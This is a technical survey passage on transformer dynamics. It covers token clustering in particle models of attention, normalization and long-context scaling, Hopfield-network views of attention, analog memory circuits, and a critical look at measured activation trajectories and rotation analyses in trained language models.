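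Well-separated groups of tokens tighten within a time of order β and then persist for a time that grows exponentially with β. Physicists call such states metastable because they look settled but don't last forever. Eventually the two closest groups merge while the others hardly move, then the next two merge, and so on. The energy stays flat for long stretches and jumps at each merger.

Bruno and colleagues also found an earlier phase, in which the tokens converge to a lower-dimensional subspace in a time that doesn't depend on β. The query, key and value matrices together determine this subspace. The tokens hardly influence one another during this phase. They then either gather into clusters or spread out within the subspace, depending on the matrices, over a time of order β. Clusters merge only after a time exponential in β.

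Rigollet simulates a transformer with 512-dimensional vectors and sets β to the square root of 512, about 22.6. Two groups with a cosine of 0.5 would then take on the order of e^(11.3), or 80,000, units of time to merge. If one layer counts as one unit, no existing model has nearly enough layers for that to happen. At realistic depths, the particle model mainly predicts several groups, and the eventual single cluster is almost irrelevant.

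This makes the theory harder to test, because it is consistent with both a model whose tokens form one cluster and a model whose tokens form five. According to existing estimates, the number of clusters should grow roughly with the square root of β when tokens start evenly spread, so quadrupling β should about double it. But these estimates come from simplified cases, mostly in one dimension, and the tokens of a real sentence don't start evenly spread.

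### Normalization and the speed of collapse

The equations become much simpler if every pair of tokens starts at the same angle. By symmetry the angles stay equal, so a single number ρ, the cosine between any two tokens, describes the whole system. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, which makes ρ = 0 a natural starting point. In the softmax model ρ changes at the rate

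dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ) (1 − ρ) ((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ))

When ρ is close to 1, the right-hand side is approximately 2(1 − ρ). The gap 1 − ρ therefore shrinks like e^(−2t), whatever the values of β and n. A gap of 0.1 falls to 0.014 after one unit of time and to 0.0018 after two.

That is the rate for post-normalization, which rescales the stream itself after each update, as the first transformers did. GPT and Llama models use pre-normalization, which lets the stream grow, and an update of the same size turns a longer vector less. Near collapse all the updates point in about the same direction, so the stream's length r grows roughly in proportion to t. The equation for the gap changes from dε/dt = −2ε to dε/dt = −2ε/t, so the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t². A gap of 0.1 at time 10 would shrink to 0.025 by time 20, compared with about 2 × 10^(−10) under post-normalization.

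If the residual stream starts at length 1 and each layer adds about 1 to its length, then 100 pre-normalized layers turn the tokens about as far as a post-normalized model does in ln(101), or 4.6, units of time. This estimate is crude, since trained layers don't all add the same amount. But it suggests that at β = 22.6, where groups need a time of order β to form, an ordinary stack of layers could end before the groups have tightened.

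Rigollet takes the difference between the two rates as support for practitioners' view that pre-normalization makes better use of depth. The accompanying simulation uses random weights, so it tests the approximation but does not show how trained models behave.

### Long contexts

Long texts speed up the collapse because softmax weights flatten as the number of tokens grows. One way to prevent this is to increase β with the logarithm of the length, β = γ log n. Some long-context models, including versions of Qwen, scale attention this way. In the equal-angle model, a token's weight on itself is proportional to n^γ, and its total weight on all the others is roughly proportional to n · n^(γρ). The two are equal when γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 at ρ = 0.5.

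The table below shows what happens on either side of that threshold for ρ = 0.5. The weights are for 10,000 tokens, and the last column gives the limit for very long texts.

| γ | β at 10,000 tokens | Weight on the token itself | Cosine between two attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 99% | 0.5 |

Below the threshold, each token receives nearly the same average of the whole text, so a single attention layer makes all the outputs point the same way. Above it, each token attends mostly to itself, so attention does almost nothing. Attention must be near the threshold to mix information between tokens without making them all alike.

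The theorem concerns the attention output before the layer adds it to the residual stream, so the stream itself changes less than the table suggests. The exact threshold also assumes that every pair of tokens is separated by the same angle, but real tokens are closer to some tokens than to others. Even so, this is probably the most useful result the particle picture has produced, because it relates a setting that engineers choose to an effect they can measure.

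### Clustering in trained models

The usual evidence for clustering is a figure that Geshkovski and colleagues made with ALBERT XLarge v2. They ran one paragraph from a random Wikipedia article through the model and computed the dot product between every pair of token vectors. More of the values were close to 1 as depth increased, up to the 24th and last layer. When they kept applying the layer, up to 48 times, the clustering became stronger.

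ALBERT is a convenient choice because it has no causal mask and uses the same weights in every layer, so it applies one rule repeatedly, as the particle model assumes. The figure shows that clustering still occurs with the multiple heads and MLPs that the theory leaves out, at least for one paragraph in one unusual model.

Cosines can also rise without any attraction. Suppose two vectors of length 1 are perpendicular, and a layer adds the same vector to both, with length 2 and perpendicular to each. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8, although neither moved in response to the other. The bias terms in an MLP could do this. Vectors with a high cosine can also still differ enough to carry a good deal of information, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 differ by 14 percent of their length.

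*OrthoRank* (2025), a paper on speeding up language models, measured token similarity in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which have different weights in each layer and 7 to 70 billion parameters. Tokens became more similar to the first token of the text in deeper layers, even when 1,000 positions away. Their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend.

A causal mask would make the first token special in the particle model too. The first token can attend only to itself, so nothing pulls it sideways and it never moves. Only the first token pulls the second, which turns towards it, and the rest eventually follow. Rigollet notes that causal attention behaves in ways closely related to unmasked attention. The Llama measurements match part of this behaviour. Once the first token has become a "sink", a token that attracts a lot of attention, it stays nearly the same from layer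 to layer and the others drift towards it.

But if all the tokens were gathering at one point, they would also become more similar to token 50. Tokens can move somewhat closer to the first token without moving closer to one another, since two vectors can each be 60 degrees from a third and still be 120 degrees from each other. The data look more like a shared drift towards one unusual vector than a general collapse, and something other than the attraction in the equation could cause that drift.

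Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested a related idea on two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each word in the vocabulary, Quemy averaged the residual-stream vectors at every position where that word came next. If layers moved these averages towards crowded regions, most steps would point towards higher density. In the smaller model, 48 percent did, compared with 49 percent when Quemy paired each step with the density around a different word, so the layers evidently moved the averages in some other way.

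This doesn't refute the particle model, because Quemy's averages combine many texts, while attention acts only within a single text. Rigollet shows that the sphere equation matches the mean-shift clustering algorithm, which moves each point uphill on the density of the points around it. So if the model is right, the tokens of a single prompt should move towards regions where that prompt's tokens are crowded together. Applying Quemy's method to single prompts would test this.

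### Distance, direction and positional encoding

Whether tokens come together also depends on whether we measure the distance between them or how similar their directions are. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, studied tokens without normalization. When the query, key and value matrices all equal the identity, the distances between these tokens never shrink, yet the same matrices make tokens cluster when normalization keeps them on the sphere. Without normalization, the vectors can move apart as they get longer, even while their directions become more similar.

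For more general weights, Pham and colleagues combine the query and key matrices into a matrix W and compute A = W(Vᵀ)^(−1), where V is the value matrix. If A is symmetric, distances shrink or stay constant when A is negative definite, and grow or stay constant when it is positive definite. If A is negative definite and W is positive definite, all the tokens shrink to zero. In the simplest example, W is the identity and V is minus the identity, so each token subtracts its weighted average from itself.

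They then trained language models whose attention weights had to satisfy either the condition for shrinking or the condition for growth. These models kept normalization and MLPs. Perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set (lower is better) was 33.05 with the shrinking condition, 32.07 with the growth condition, and 32.37 with no constraint. These differences are small, and the tokens' motion may not account for all of them, because constraining the weights also changes what the attention heads can compute.

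Positional encoding matters in this model if it enters the attention scores separately. Adding a fixed position vector to each token only shifts the point that the tokens converge to. Rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, adds a term that can make token lengths and distances grow instead of shrink. In a trained model with normalization and MLPs removed, they grew faster with rotary encoding than with the older sinusoidal encoding. Adding a learned negative term to W to discourage shrinking lowered the rotary model's test perplexity from 32.35 to 32.04.

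Pham and colleagues also looked for clusters in complete models. Token paths in the later layers of their 24-layer model formed groups with similar shapes, and they saw similar behaviour in an unmodified GPT-2. For models with different weights in each layer, this is better evidence than the results from ALBERT. However, the paths were projected onto two dimensions, where vectors that are far apart in the full space can look close together. The paths also formed multiple groups rather than the single cluster of the theorem.

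### Random value matrices

An untrained transformer normally has independent random weights in every layer, so the basic model's identity matrices don't describe it. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave each layer its own random value matrix and kept the query and key matrices fixed. They divided each layer's update by √L, where L is the number of layers. In the limit of many layers, the tokens' paths become a random motion on the sphere. The same randomness affects all the tokens because they pass through the same matrices.

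For two tokens they proved that there are only two possible endings: the tokens merge, or they settle in exactly opposite directions. Merging is always possible. With query and key matrices that leave the dot products unchanged, the opposite ending has a positive probability if

d − 2 < cosh(2β)

where d is the number of dimensions and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. For d = 4 this requires β above 0.66, and for d = 4,096 it requires β above 4.5. Because cosh grows exponentially, even very wide models don't need a large β.

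With identity weights, two opposite tokens are in an unstable equilibrium, and any small perturbation brings them together. With a random matrix, the opposite and identical arrangements behave less differently. If two tokens are x and −x, their attention averages also point in opposite directions, and multiplying both by the same matrix gives opposite updates. So opposite tokens remain opposite whatever the matrix is, just as identical tokens remain identical.

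Fedorov and colleagues proved this only for two tokens. In simulations with more tokens, opposite pairs also appeared and lasted, and the researchers conjecture that these pairs are stable. They saw none of the long-lived intermediate groups of the basic model, and at larger β their tokens settled much faster than in the model without randomness. This is a problem for the idea that metastability preserves information in deep transformers, since the long-lived groups may depend on using the same value matrix in every layer.

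Tokens that gather at two opposite poles preserve only slightly more detail than tokens that gather at a single point, because they all still lie on one line and their directions differ only in sign. The result contradicts the prediction of one cluster but not the broader prediction that attention destroys detail.

They also trained a 128-layer image classifier that consisted only of attention and normalization. It was more accurate on CIFAR-10 when each layer started with its own random value matrix than when every layer started with the identity. The starting weights therefore matter in very deep attention stacks, but clustering may not have caused the difference, because random weights also let the layers start out doing different things.

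### What an MLP changes

In *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026) added an MLP with fixed weights to the energy function. Attention alone can have resting states in which the tokens are spread smoothly over the sphere, but with an MLP the resting states generally consist of separate points, even though the MLP moves each token independently. If tokens attract each other, the state of highest energy is still a single cluster, and the MLP determines where on the sphere it lies. They ruled out a single cluster only for tokens that repel each other, and the precise limits they proved are for tokens on a circle.

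Training the MLP can change whether tokens stay clustered. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) kept the attention weights fixed and trained only the MLP. The training objective combined a loss that depended on the tokens' final positions with a penalty on large MLP weights. They proved that, in a deep enough network, the best solution keeps the tokens close to a clustered state except near the input and output. In simulations, the tokens clustered in the early layers, stayed clustered through the middle ones and moved apart in the last few.

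The penalty explains why. Holding the tokens apart against the pull of attention would take large MLP weights in every layer, and the loss doesn't depend on where the tokens are in the middle. It is cheaper to let them cluster and push them out just before the end. Economists and control engineers know this pattern as a turnpike, after the driver who joins a motorway for most of a long journey even though neither end of the journey is on it. The theorem puts it as a bound on how far the energy can be from its clustered value at depth t in a network of total depth T:

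energy gap ≤ C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T−t)))

The constants C and a don't depend on T, so a deeper network has a longer middle stretch but end regions of the same size. Simulations with 64 particles on a circle behaved this way at depths of 40, 80 and 120. Strong random noise weakened the clustering, but the tokens still responded to the loss at the end.

The proof assumes that the tokens start with some bias towards a cluster, and that the attention weights are symmetric and the same at every depth. The loss is also simpler than a language model's, because it depends on the tokens as a group and not on the prediction at each position. Next-word prediction penalizes merging much more directly, so the middle layers would have to preserve small differences between tokens for the last few layers to amplify.

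Isobe and colleagues point to some similarities with pretrained models, which often suffer little damage when a large block of middle layers is removed, but don't claim their model explains them. In their theory, the MLP weights become exponentially small away from the final layers. This fits poorly with the Llama measurements by Csordás, Manning and Potts, in which removing a layer from the first half strongly changed what later layers did. If the turnpike were the main reason for the shape of the stack, most of those layers should have contributed little.

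### Adding a controller

If attention does tend to make tokens alike, designers could counteract that tendency directly. In *PIDformer*, Nguyen, Uribe and colleagues (2024) borrowed the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller from engineering. This controller corrects a system according to how far it is from a target, adding together one correction proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far and one to how fast the error is changing.

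The controlled system is attention with fixed weights, which moves each token's value vector towards a weighted average of all the tokens' value vectors. Repeated averaging makes every token the same. The target for each token is a scaled copy of its value vector from the first layer, so the error measures how much of the original detail has disappeared.

A small example shows what the first two corrections do. Let two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and let each attend equally to both. The gap g between them follows dg/dt = −g and goes to zero. If the target is the original gap of 1, proportional control with strength λ changes the equation to

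dg/dt = −g + λ(1 − g)

The gap now settles at λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.9 for λ = 9. Proportional control alone never brings it back to 1, because the correction disappears when the error does. The integral term keeps adding to the correction as long as any error remains, so if the system is stable, the gap returns to 1. As with the amplifier, a high gain can make the system overshoot.

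Nguyen and colleagues proved that the controlled system avoids the collapse and is less sensitive to disturbances in its input. They reported improvements over standard transformers in image classification, image segmentation and language modelling. The 2026 survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* treats PIDformer as a prime example of using feedback control to improve an architecture.

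The word "feedback" fits PIDformer's continuous equation better than its network. When the equation is divided into layers, each layer receives the first layer's values through an extra connection and compares them with its own. These connections only run forward, so the network is a feedback controller unrolled into a feedforward stack.

PIDformer also corrects a more severe collapse than the one in a standard transformer. In Nguyen and colleagues' derivation, each layer's attention output replaces the previous values. A standard transformer's residual stream already carries the original token vector to every layer, although later additions can outweigh it. Part of PIDformer's benefit may therefore come from giving the upper layers a stronger copy of the input.

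## Attention as one step of a memory circuit that settles

The particle model lets every token move at once, but researchers who compare attention with memory follow one token and hold the others fixed. The fixed tokens act as stored patterns, and attention moves the remaining token towards the patterns it most resembles. The comparison starts from the Hopfield network, a memory whose units feed back on one another until they stop changing.

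### From Hopfield networks to attention

In John Hopfield's 1982 network, each unit has the value 1 or −1 and receives the values of all the units through weighted connections. The weight between two units is positive if they mostly agree in the stored patterns and negative if they mostly differ. At each step, every unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total.

Suppose the network stores only (1, 1, −1, −1) and starts at (1, −1, −1, −1), where the second value is wrong. The three correct values outweigh the wrong one, so one step restores the pattern and further steps don't change it. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives the network's energy as −½qᵀWq, where q lists the units' values and W holds the weights. In this example, the energy falls from −2 to −8. Since the energy falls with every change and the number of possible states is finite, the network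 must eventually stop changing.

These networks can't store much. A network of 1,000 units holds about 138 random patterns, even if we allow small errors in recall. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, built on newer versions with far greater capacity. They let the state and the patterns be ordinary vectors and derived the update

ξ → X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

Here ξ is the current state and the columns of X are the stored patterns. Xᵀξ scores each pattern by its dot product with the state, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and X averages the patterns with those weights. Apart from constants, the energy is

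E = −(1/β) log Σ_i e^(β x_i·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ

The first term is low when the state resembles a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated updates bring the energy down to its value at a resting point. They also proved that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors.

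The update is almost exactly the calculation in an attention head. The state is the query, the stored patterns are the keys, and β is one over the square root of the head's dimension. The update returns an average of keys, whereas attention returns an average of values, so Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the result by another matrix, which makes each value a linear function of its key. A transformer is less restricted because it computes values from the residual stream with a separate matrix.

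### The first step and the rest

Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query is (0.6, 0.4) and β = 5. The scores are 0.6 and 0.4, and multiplying by β gives 3 and 2, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The new state is therefore (0.73, 0.27). Repeating the update gives:

| Updates | First coordinate | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.4027 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.4466 |
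| 2 | 0.91 | −0.4952 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −0.5013 |
| 4 | 0.99 | −0.5014 |

The state settles at about 0.993, a little short of the stored pattern because the other pattern still has a small weight. If β were below 2, the same query would settle at (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns. Larger memories can also settle near the average of a group of similar patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues found that transformer heads in the first layers mostly average over everything, while heads in higher layers average over subsets.

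An attention layer takes only the first step. The next layer has different weights and computes new queries and keys from the changed stream, so it searches a different memory. A standard layer also adds its result to the stream instead of replacing the state. In the example, adding the result each time would take the first coordinate from 0.60 to 1.33, 2.30 and 3.30, and it would never settle, because the update has no counterpart to the energy's second term.

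One step can be enough if the patterns are far apart. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the error after a single update shrinks exponentially with β times the separation between patterns. With β = 50, the example would reach 0.99995 in one step. But this result explains only heads that pick out a single token, and they report that many heads average over several.

In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) found a case where stopping after one step is better than settling. They gave a single attention layer 500 clean vectors from some distribution and one noisy vector, and trained it to recover the clean version of the noisy one. The distribution changed from prompt to prompt, so the layer had to infer it from the clean vectors. The trained layer's error was close to the lowest possible. For softmax attention, its output matched one step of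 gradient descent on an energy like the one above.

The two-pattern example shows why further steps can hurt. Suppose the query is one of the two patterns, each equally likely, plus random noise with a variance of 0.2 in each coordinate. The probability that the original was (1, 0) is then 0.73, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is (0.73, 0.27), which is the result of the first step. Its expected squared error is 0.39. The settled state has a larger error, 0.53, because it is close to (1, 0) even though the original has a 0.27 probability of being (0, 1). Smart and colleagues also show a case with heavy noise in which repeated updates can carry the state to a distant minimum that no longer depends on the query.

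### A circuit that settles

Bacvanski, You, Hopfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits*, designed an electronic circuit that performs all the steps as one continuous process. The circuit has two groups of artificial neurons. Visible neurons hold the state, and each hidden neuron represents a stored pattern. Their wires form a grid, with a resistor wherever a visible neuron's wire crosses a hidden neuron's wire. The resistor's conductance (how easily it passes current) is the weight between the two neurons.

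Current can flow through a resistor in either direction, so each resistor serves as the weight in both directions between a visible and a hidden neuron. Currents that meet on a wire add up, which computes the weighted sums. Each neuron stores its value as the voltage on a capacitor, which charges or drains as current arrives. Amplifiers cancel an unwanted contribution from the neuron's own voltage. A transistor's current grows exponentially with its input voltage, so a group of transistors that share a fixed total current computes the softmax.

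If the hidden neurons respond much faster than the visible ones, the visible voltages v follow

τ dv/dt = X softmax(β(Xᵀv + b)) − v

where τ is the visible neurons' response time and b corrects for patterns of different lengths. When all the patterns have the same length, a single Euler step of size τ gives the attention update. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) likewise derives self-attention as the limit in which the hidden neurons respond instantly. The circuit doesn't need to reach that limit. In Bacvanski and colleagues' simplest example, hidden neurons ten times as fast as the visible ones were enough.

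That example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Each of the four hidden neurons stores one row of the truth table, such as (1, 0, 1). The circuit holds two visible neurons at the input values and starts the third at 0.5. For inputs 1 and 0, the hidden neuron for the matching row comes to dominate, and the third visible neuron's voltage rises to 1. A larger network stores the 16 valid words of a 7-bit error-correcting code and repairs any single flipped bit.

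The last example resembles a small language model. It has a hidden neuron for each token in the context, with that token's vector as its weights, plus 16 learned patterns in place of an MLP. The visible neurons settle on a vector that encodes the next token. To generate more text, a controller adds a hidden neuron for the new token and lets the circuit settle again. The 362-parameter model correctly predicted the parity of all 52 bit strings in its test set. These results come from simulations, but the designers estimate that real circuits would settle in tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, almost regardless of size, until the grid is so large that its wiring slows it down.

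The voltages in a settled circuit have stopped changing, so a late reading gives the same answer. The circuit also corrects small disturbances. If noise pushes the settled state in the two-pattern example from 0.993 to 0.893, the next two updates bring it back to 0.981 and then 0.992. A large enough disturbance would send it to the other pattern.

This protection doesn't extend to a faulty resistor, which changes the stored pattern itself, just as a change in B altered the gain of the feedback amplifier. Bacvanski and colleagues list mismatched components and noise among the open problems. *A Hardware-aware Hopfield Network with a Nonlinear Memristor Array* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that softmax memories are vulnerable to noise because they store each pattern separately, and proposes spreading every memory across all the weights. The circuit also isn't guaranteed to settle in time.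 For the parity model, Bacvanski and colleagues added a training penalty on voltages that were still changing at readout.

A single attention step does not correct errors in the query. Changing the query from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.61, 0.39) raises the first coordinate after one step from 0.731 to 0.750, so an error of 0.01 nearly doubles. If the updates continue, the first coordinate ends at 0.993 for both queries. Later layers may still shrink the error, but they don't repeat the same search, so this depends on what they learned. An ordinary transformer has no timing problem, because its answer always comes after the last layer. In the denoising task, a single step gives a better answer because it depends on the query, although this dependence also makes it sensitive to noise.

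### What an energy function requires

A network may never settle if the weight from one unit to another differs from the weight back. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1's value. Starting from (1, 1), the pair moves to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1). An energy function can't decrease at every step of this cycle, because it would then have two different values at (1, 1). Hopfield's proof requires the weights in both directions to be equal, which the shared resistors guarantee.

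For attention, the corresponding condition is that certain weight matrices are tied. Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) worked out which ones in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, for a token that moves while its context stays fixed. The energy depends on scores, which are dot products between the token and vectors computed from the context. The gradient of a dot product with respect to the token is the other vector, so the vector a head uses to score a context token must also be the one it adds to the residual stream. This holds if the key matrix is also used as the value matrix and the query matrix is also used as the output matrix. A gated MLP, the kind in Llama models, needs a similar tie between its first and last matrices.

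Standard transformers learn all these matrices separately. Rotary position encoding also causes difficulty because it makes the tied weights depend on both tokens' positions. Xu and colleagues avoided this with a simpler encoding that adds a position-dependent number to each attention score.

They then trained tied models with hundreds of millions of parameters at most. Tying the attention matrices halved the number of attention parameters and made predictions only slightly worse. A second gradient step within each layer helped, and attention with two steps could outperform the Llama baseline. Three or more steps gave no consistent gain. Running an ordinary residual sublayer twice did little, so the benefit of the second step seems to depend on the energy structure. These results show that small models can do without the extra freedom of untied matrices, but not that ordinary training brings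 the matrices close to the tied form.

Even a fully tied transformer would not descend a single energy from its first layer to its last, because each layer has its own energy and changes the context that defines the next layer's energy. If all the tokens move at once, as in the particle model with its interaction energy, the conditions for descending an energy are stricter. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) relaxes them. For a single head in continuous time, the product of the query and key matrices need not be symmetric, provided that its asymmetric part has no effect on the current tokens, but the value matrix must still equal the symmetric part of that product. With several heads, each must also act on its own set of directions, perpendicular to those of the others. The proof leaves out normalization, and ordinary training does not enforce these conditions.

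### Recurrent attention without an energy

Tomihari and Karakida then dropped the energy requirement and studied the Jacobian. Their main model applies one multi-head attention layer repeatedly. At each pass it adds the attention output and the original input to the state, then normalizes the result. The model has no MLP, causal mask or positional encoding, and it uses post-normalization, unlike GPT and Llama models.

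They proved that one pass can stretch a small disturbance by at most

(γ/R)(1 + η‖J‖)

where ‖J‖ is the most that attention alone can stretch it, η is the step size, R is the length of the shortest token vector entering normalization, and γ is the largest of normalization's learned scale factors. Long vectors therefore make the model less sensitive. The bound can be greater than 1, so it limits how fast disturbances grow without guaranteeing that they shrink.

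Normalization also keeps a rotating state from growing. Euler's method makes such a state spiral outwards, because each step follows a straight line off the circle. If each step moves the state sideways by a distance equal to the state's current length, the state becomes 1.41 times as long with each step and 32 times as long after ten. Normalization cancels this growth by dividing the state by its length. Tomihari and Karakida proved that in a simplified model where every direction rotates at the same speed, no eigenvalue of the normalized step exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the state can keep rotating without diverging.

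They trained the attention loop to solve Sudoku puzzles and measured its largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a tiny disturbance grows. Nearby states converge if the exponent is negative and separate if it is positive. The most accurate models had an exponent of about 0.1, which multiplies a disturbance by five over the 16 passes used in training. A version trained on a small text collection had an exponent of 0.196, which multiplies a disturbance by 23 over 16 passes. Its validation loss was 5.67, compared with 5.58 for a somewhat larger GPT-2.

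Models that met the energy conditions had negative exponents, as the theory predicts, and were less accurate. This comparison is weak because those models were unstable to train, so Tomihari and Karakida stopped after one pass through the data, compared with 100 for the main models. In a second, more convincing experiment, they added a penalty that pushed the weights towards the energy conditions. As they strengthened it, both the exponent and the accuracy fell. Some of the accuracy loss came from the method's requirement that certain matrices be orthogonal, which lowered accuracy even with the penalty at zero. A different penalty, which kept each weight matrix's largest stretching factor near 1, improved accuracy.

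The best models' states stayed bounded but didn't settle. In one test, Tomihari and Karakida ran the loop for 128 passes, disturbed the state slightly and continued. The disturbed and undisturbed states moved apart exponentially while jumping back and forth between two clusters. Yet running the Sudoku model for more passes than it had in training made its answers more accurate. This may be possible because the model reads out its answer from the lengths of certain combinations of the state's components, which can stay the same while the components rotate. Designers who want a real fixed point can train for one, as in equilibrium language models.

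A related network of artificial oscillators has a "pseudo-energy" that tends to fall as the network runs, although no theorem guarantees this. The pseudo-energy is low when the state points in the same direction as the input plus the attention output. On Sudoku, Tomihari and Karakida found that the state increasingly aligned with the directions in which attention's Jacobian has its largest eigenvalues. By the end, the top 2 percent of directions accounted for nearly 40 percent of the state's squared length. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix has the same effect, so the pseudo-energy can fall without the state approaching a stored pattern.

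## Measuring how activations and disturbances move through trained models

Anyone with a model's weights can check whether the residual stream follows a regular path through the layers, and whether it returns to that path after a disturbance. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did this for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using methods that neuroscientists developed for recordings of many neurons. They reported smooth paths, rotations and attractor-like behaviour. In a 2026 follow-up, they studied how small disturbances pass through three models.

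The 2025 study ran 1,000 short passages of Wikipedia text through Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. It recorded the stream only at each passage's last token, before every attention sublayer and every MLP, which gave 64 snapshots per passage. The study calls each of the 4,096 coordinates a "unit", by analogy with a recorded neuron.

Most units started near zero, grew in magnitude with depth and kept their sign. Across the 1,000 passages, a unit's value in one snapshot correlated strongly with its value in the next, above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and higher in later ones. The residual connection could account for this result, which surprised Fernando and Guitchounts because nothing in the architecture ties a piece of information to a single coordinate. The connection copies every coordinate forward and adds a sublayer's output to it. If that output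 is uncorrelated with the unit's current value and has three quarters of its standard deviation across passages, the correlation between snapshots is still 0.8. It would be equally high along any other direction in the stream.

They also measured speed, the length of the vector that each sublayer adds. Speed was fairly steady in the early layers and rose most steeply in the last third of the model, while the stream's direction changed less and less. Both can happen because the stream gets longer. A step of length 3 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns it by 17 degrees, but a step of length 10 turns a vector of length 100 by only 6 degrees. Whether the stream "accelerates" therefore depends on whether speed is measured in absolute terms or relative to the stream's length. Csordás and colleagues found that, by the relative measure, layer outputs in the larger Llama 3.1 70B drop sharply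 near the middle.

Mutual information, which measures any kind of dependence between two quantities, fell steeply in the early layers while the correlations rose. This is surprising because the two rise together for normally distributed quantities: a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 0.51 nats of mutual information, and a correlation of 0.95 to 1.16. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model replaces complex relationships with simpler, linear ones. But the drop may instead come from how they estimated mutual information. Their published formula adds up probability densities without multiplying by the area each one covers, and densities fall as values spread out. Unless their code corrects for this, the estimate would drop simply because the activations grow.

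### Counting rotations

To look for rotations, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's activation against its slope, which is how fast the activation changes from one snapshot to the next. They joined the 64 points in order and added up how far the path turned. The paths made 10.74 full rotations on average, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled. They likened the paths to unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that a system would repeat forever if undisturbed but leaves after the slightest push.

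Almost any quantity that goes up and down will trace loops in a plot like this. The point moves right in the upper half of the plot, where the slope is positive, and left in the lower half, where the slope is negative. The path therefore tends to run clockwise, and each rise and fall adds roughly one loop, even if the timing is irregular.

A random walk has no cycles, since each step is independent of the ones before, but the same method still counts rotations in it. If the steps are normally distributed and the slope at each point is half the difference between the values on either side, the path turns by 1/(4√2), or 0.177, of a circle per point on average. A path through 64 snapshots has 62 such turns, so a random walk makes about 11 rotations, close to the 10.74 that Llama's units made.

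Shuffling the layers is a weak control for rotation because it destroys every kind of order, including the similarity between neighbouring snapshots. The near-zero result suggests that the shuffle moved each activation together with its old slope. If Fernando and Guitchounts had computed new slopes after shuffling, even pure noise would have turned clockwise. Moving the pairs breaks the link between an activation and its slope, which is what makes the path turn. A random walk with the same step sizes as Llama's would have been a much better comparison. Their later, shorter conference version of the study leaves out the rotations.

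### Rotations in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar finding since 2012, when Churchland and colleagues reported "rotational dynamics" in the motor cortex of monkeys. Their method searches for a plane in which the combined activity of many neurons circles in the same direction during different movements. They took the rotations as evidence that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system, rather than as a set of neurons that each represent some feature of the movement.

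In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reanalyzed the same data from 218 neurons and 108 reaching movements. The neurons peaked in roughly the same order whatever the movement. The researchers then simulated 218 neurons with bell-shaped responses of random height, each peaking a millisecond after the one before. The simulation didn't include muscles or movement, but Churchland's method still found rotations in it, as long as the responses started at different times in different conditions. One of the method's preprocessing steps makes this difference in timing necessary. When all the neurons peaked together, the rotations disappeared.

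Researchers have also disagreed about controls. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) describes how researchers replaced the original shuffle with a more complex one because the original couldn't distinguish meaningful rotations from trivial ones. Others then objected that these shuffles mostly destroyed the data, and proposed a third, which supported the original claim. Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that the rotations are typically the same thing as waves of activity passing through the population.

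Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, can add oscillations of its own. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Shinn showing that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains one way this happens. Suppose every neuron follows the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but with a slightly different time shift τ. For small shifts,

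z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ z′(t)

so the population varies in two ways, one following the signal and the other its slope. Plotting these two components against each other draws a loop, even though each neuron rose and fell only once.

Random walks also look orderly after PCA. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) were interested in plots of how a network's weights move during training. They proved that when a random walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, its projection onto the k-th component follows the curve cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number and n is the total number of steps. The first component contains about 60 percent of the variance, and the first two together contain about 80 percent. Plotting these two components against each other gives a smooth parabola.

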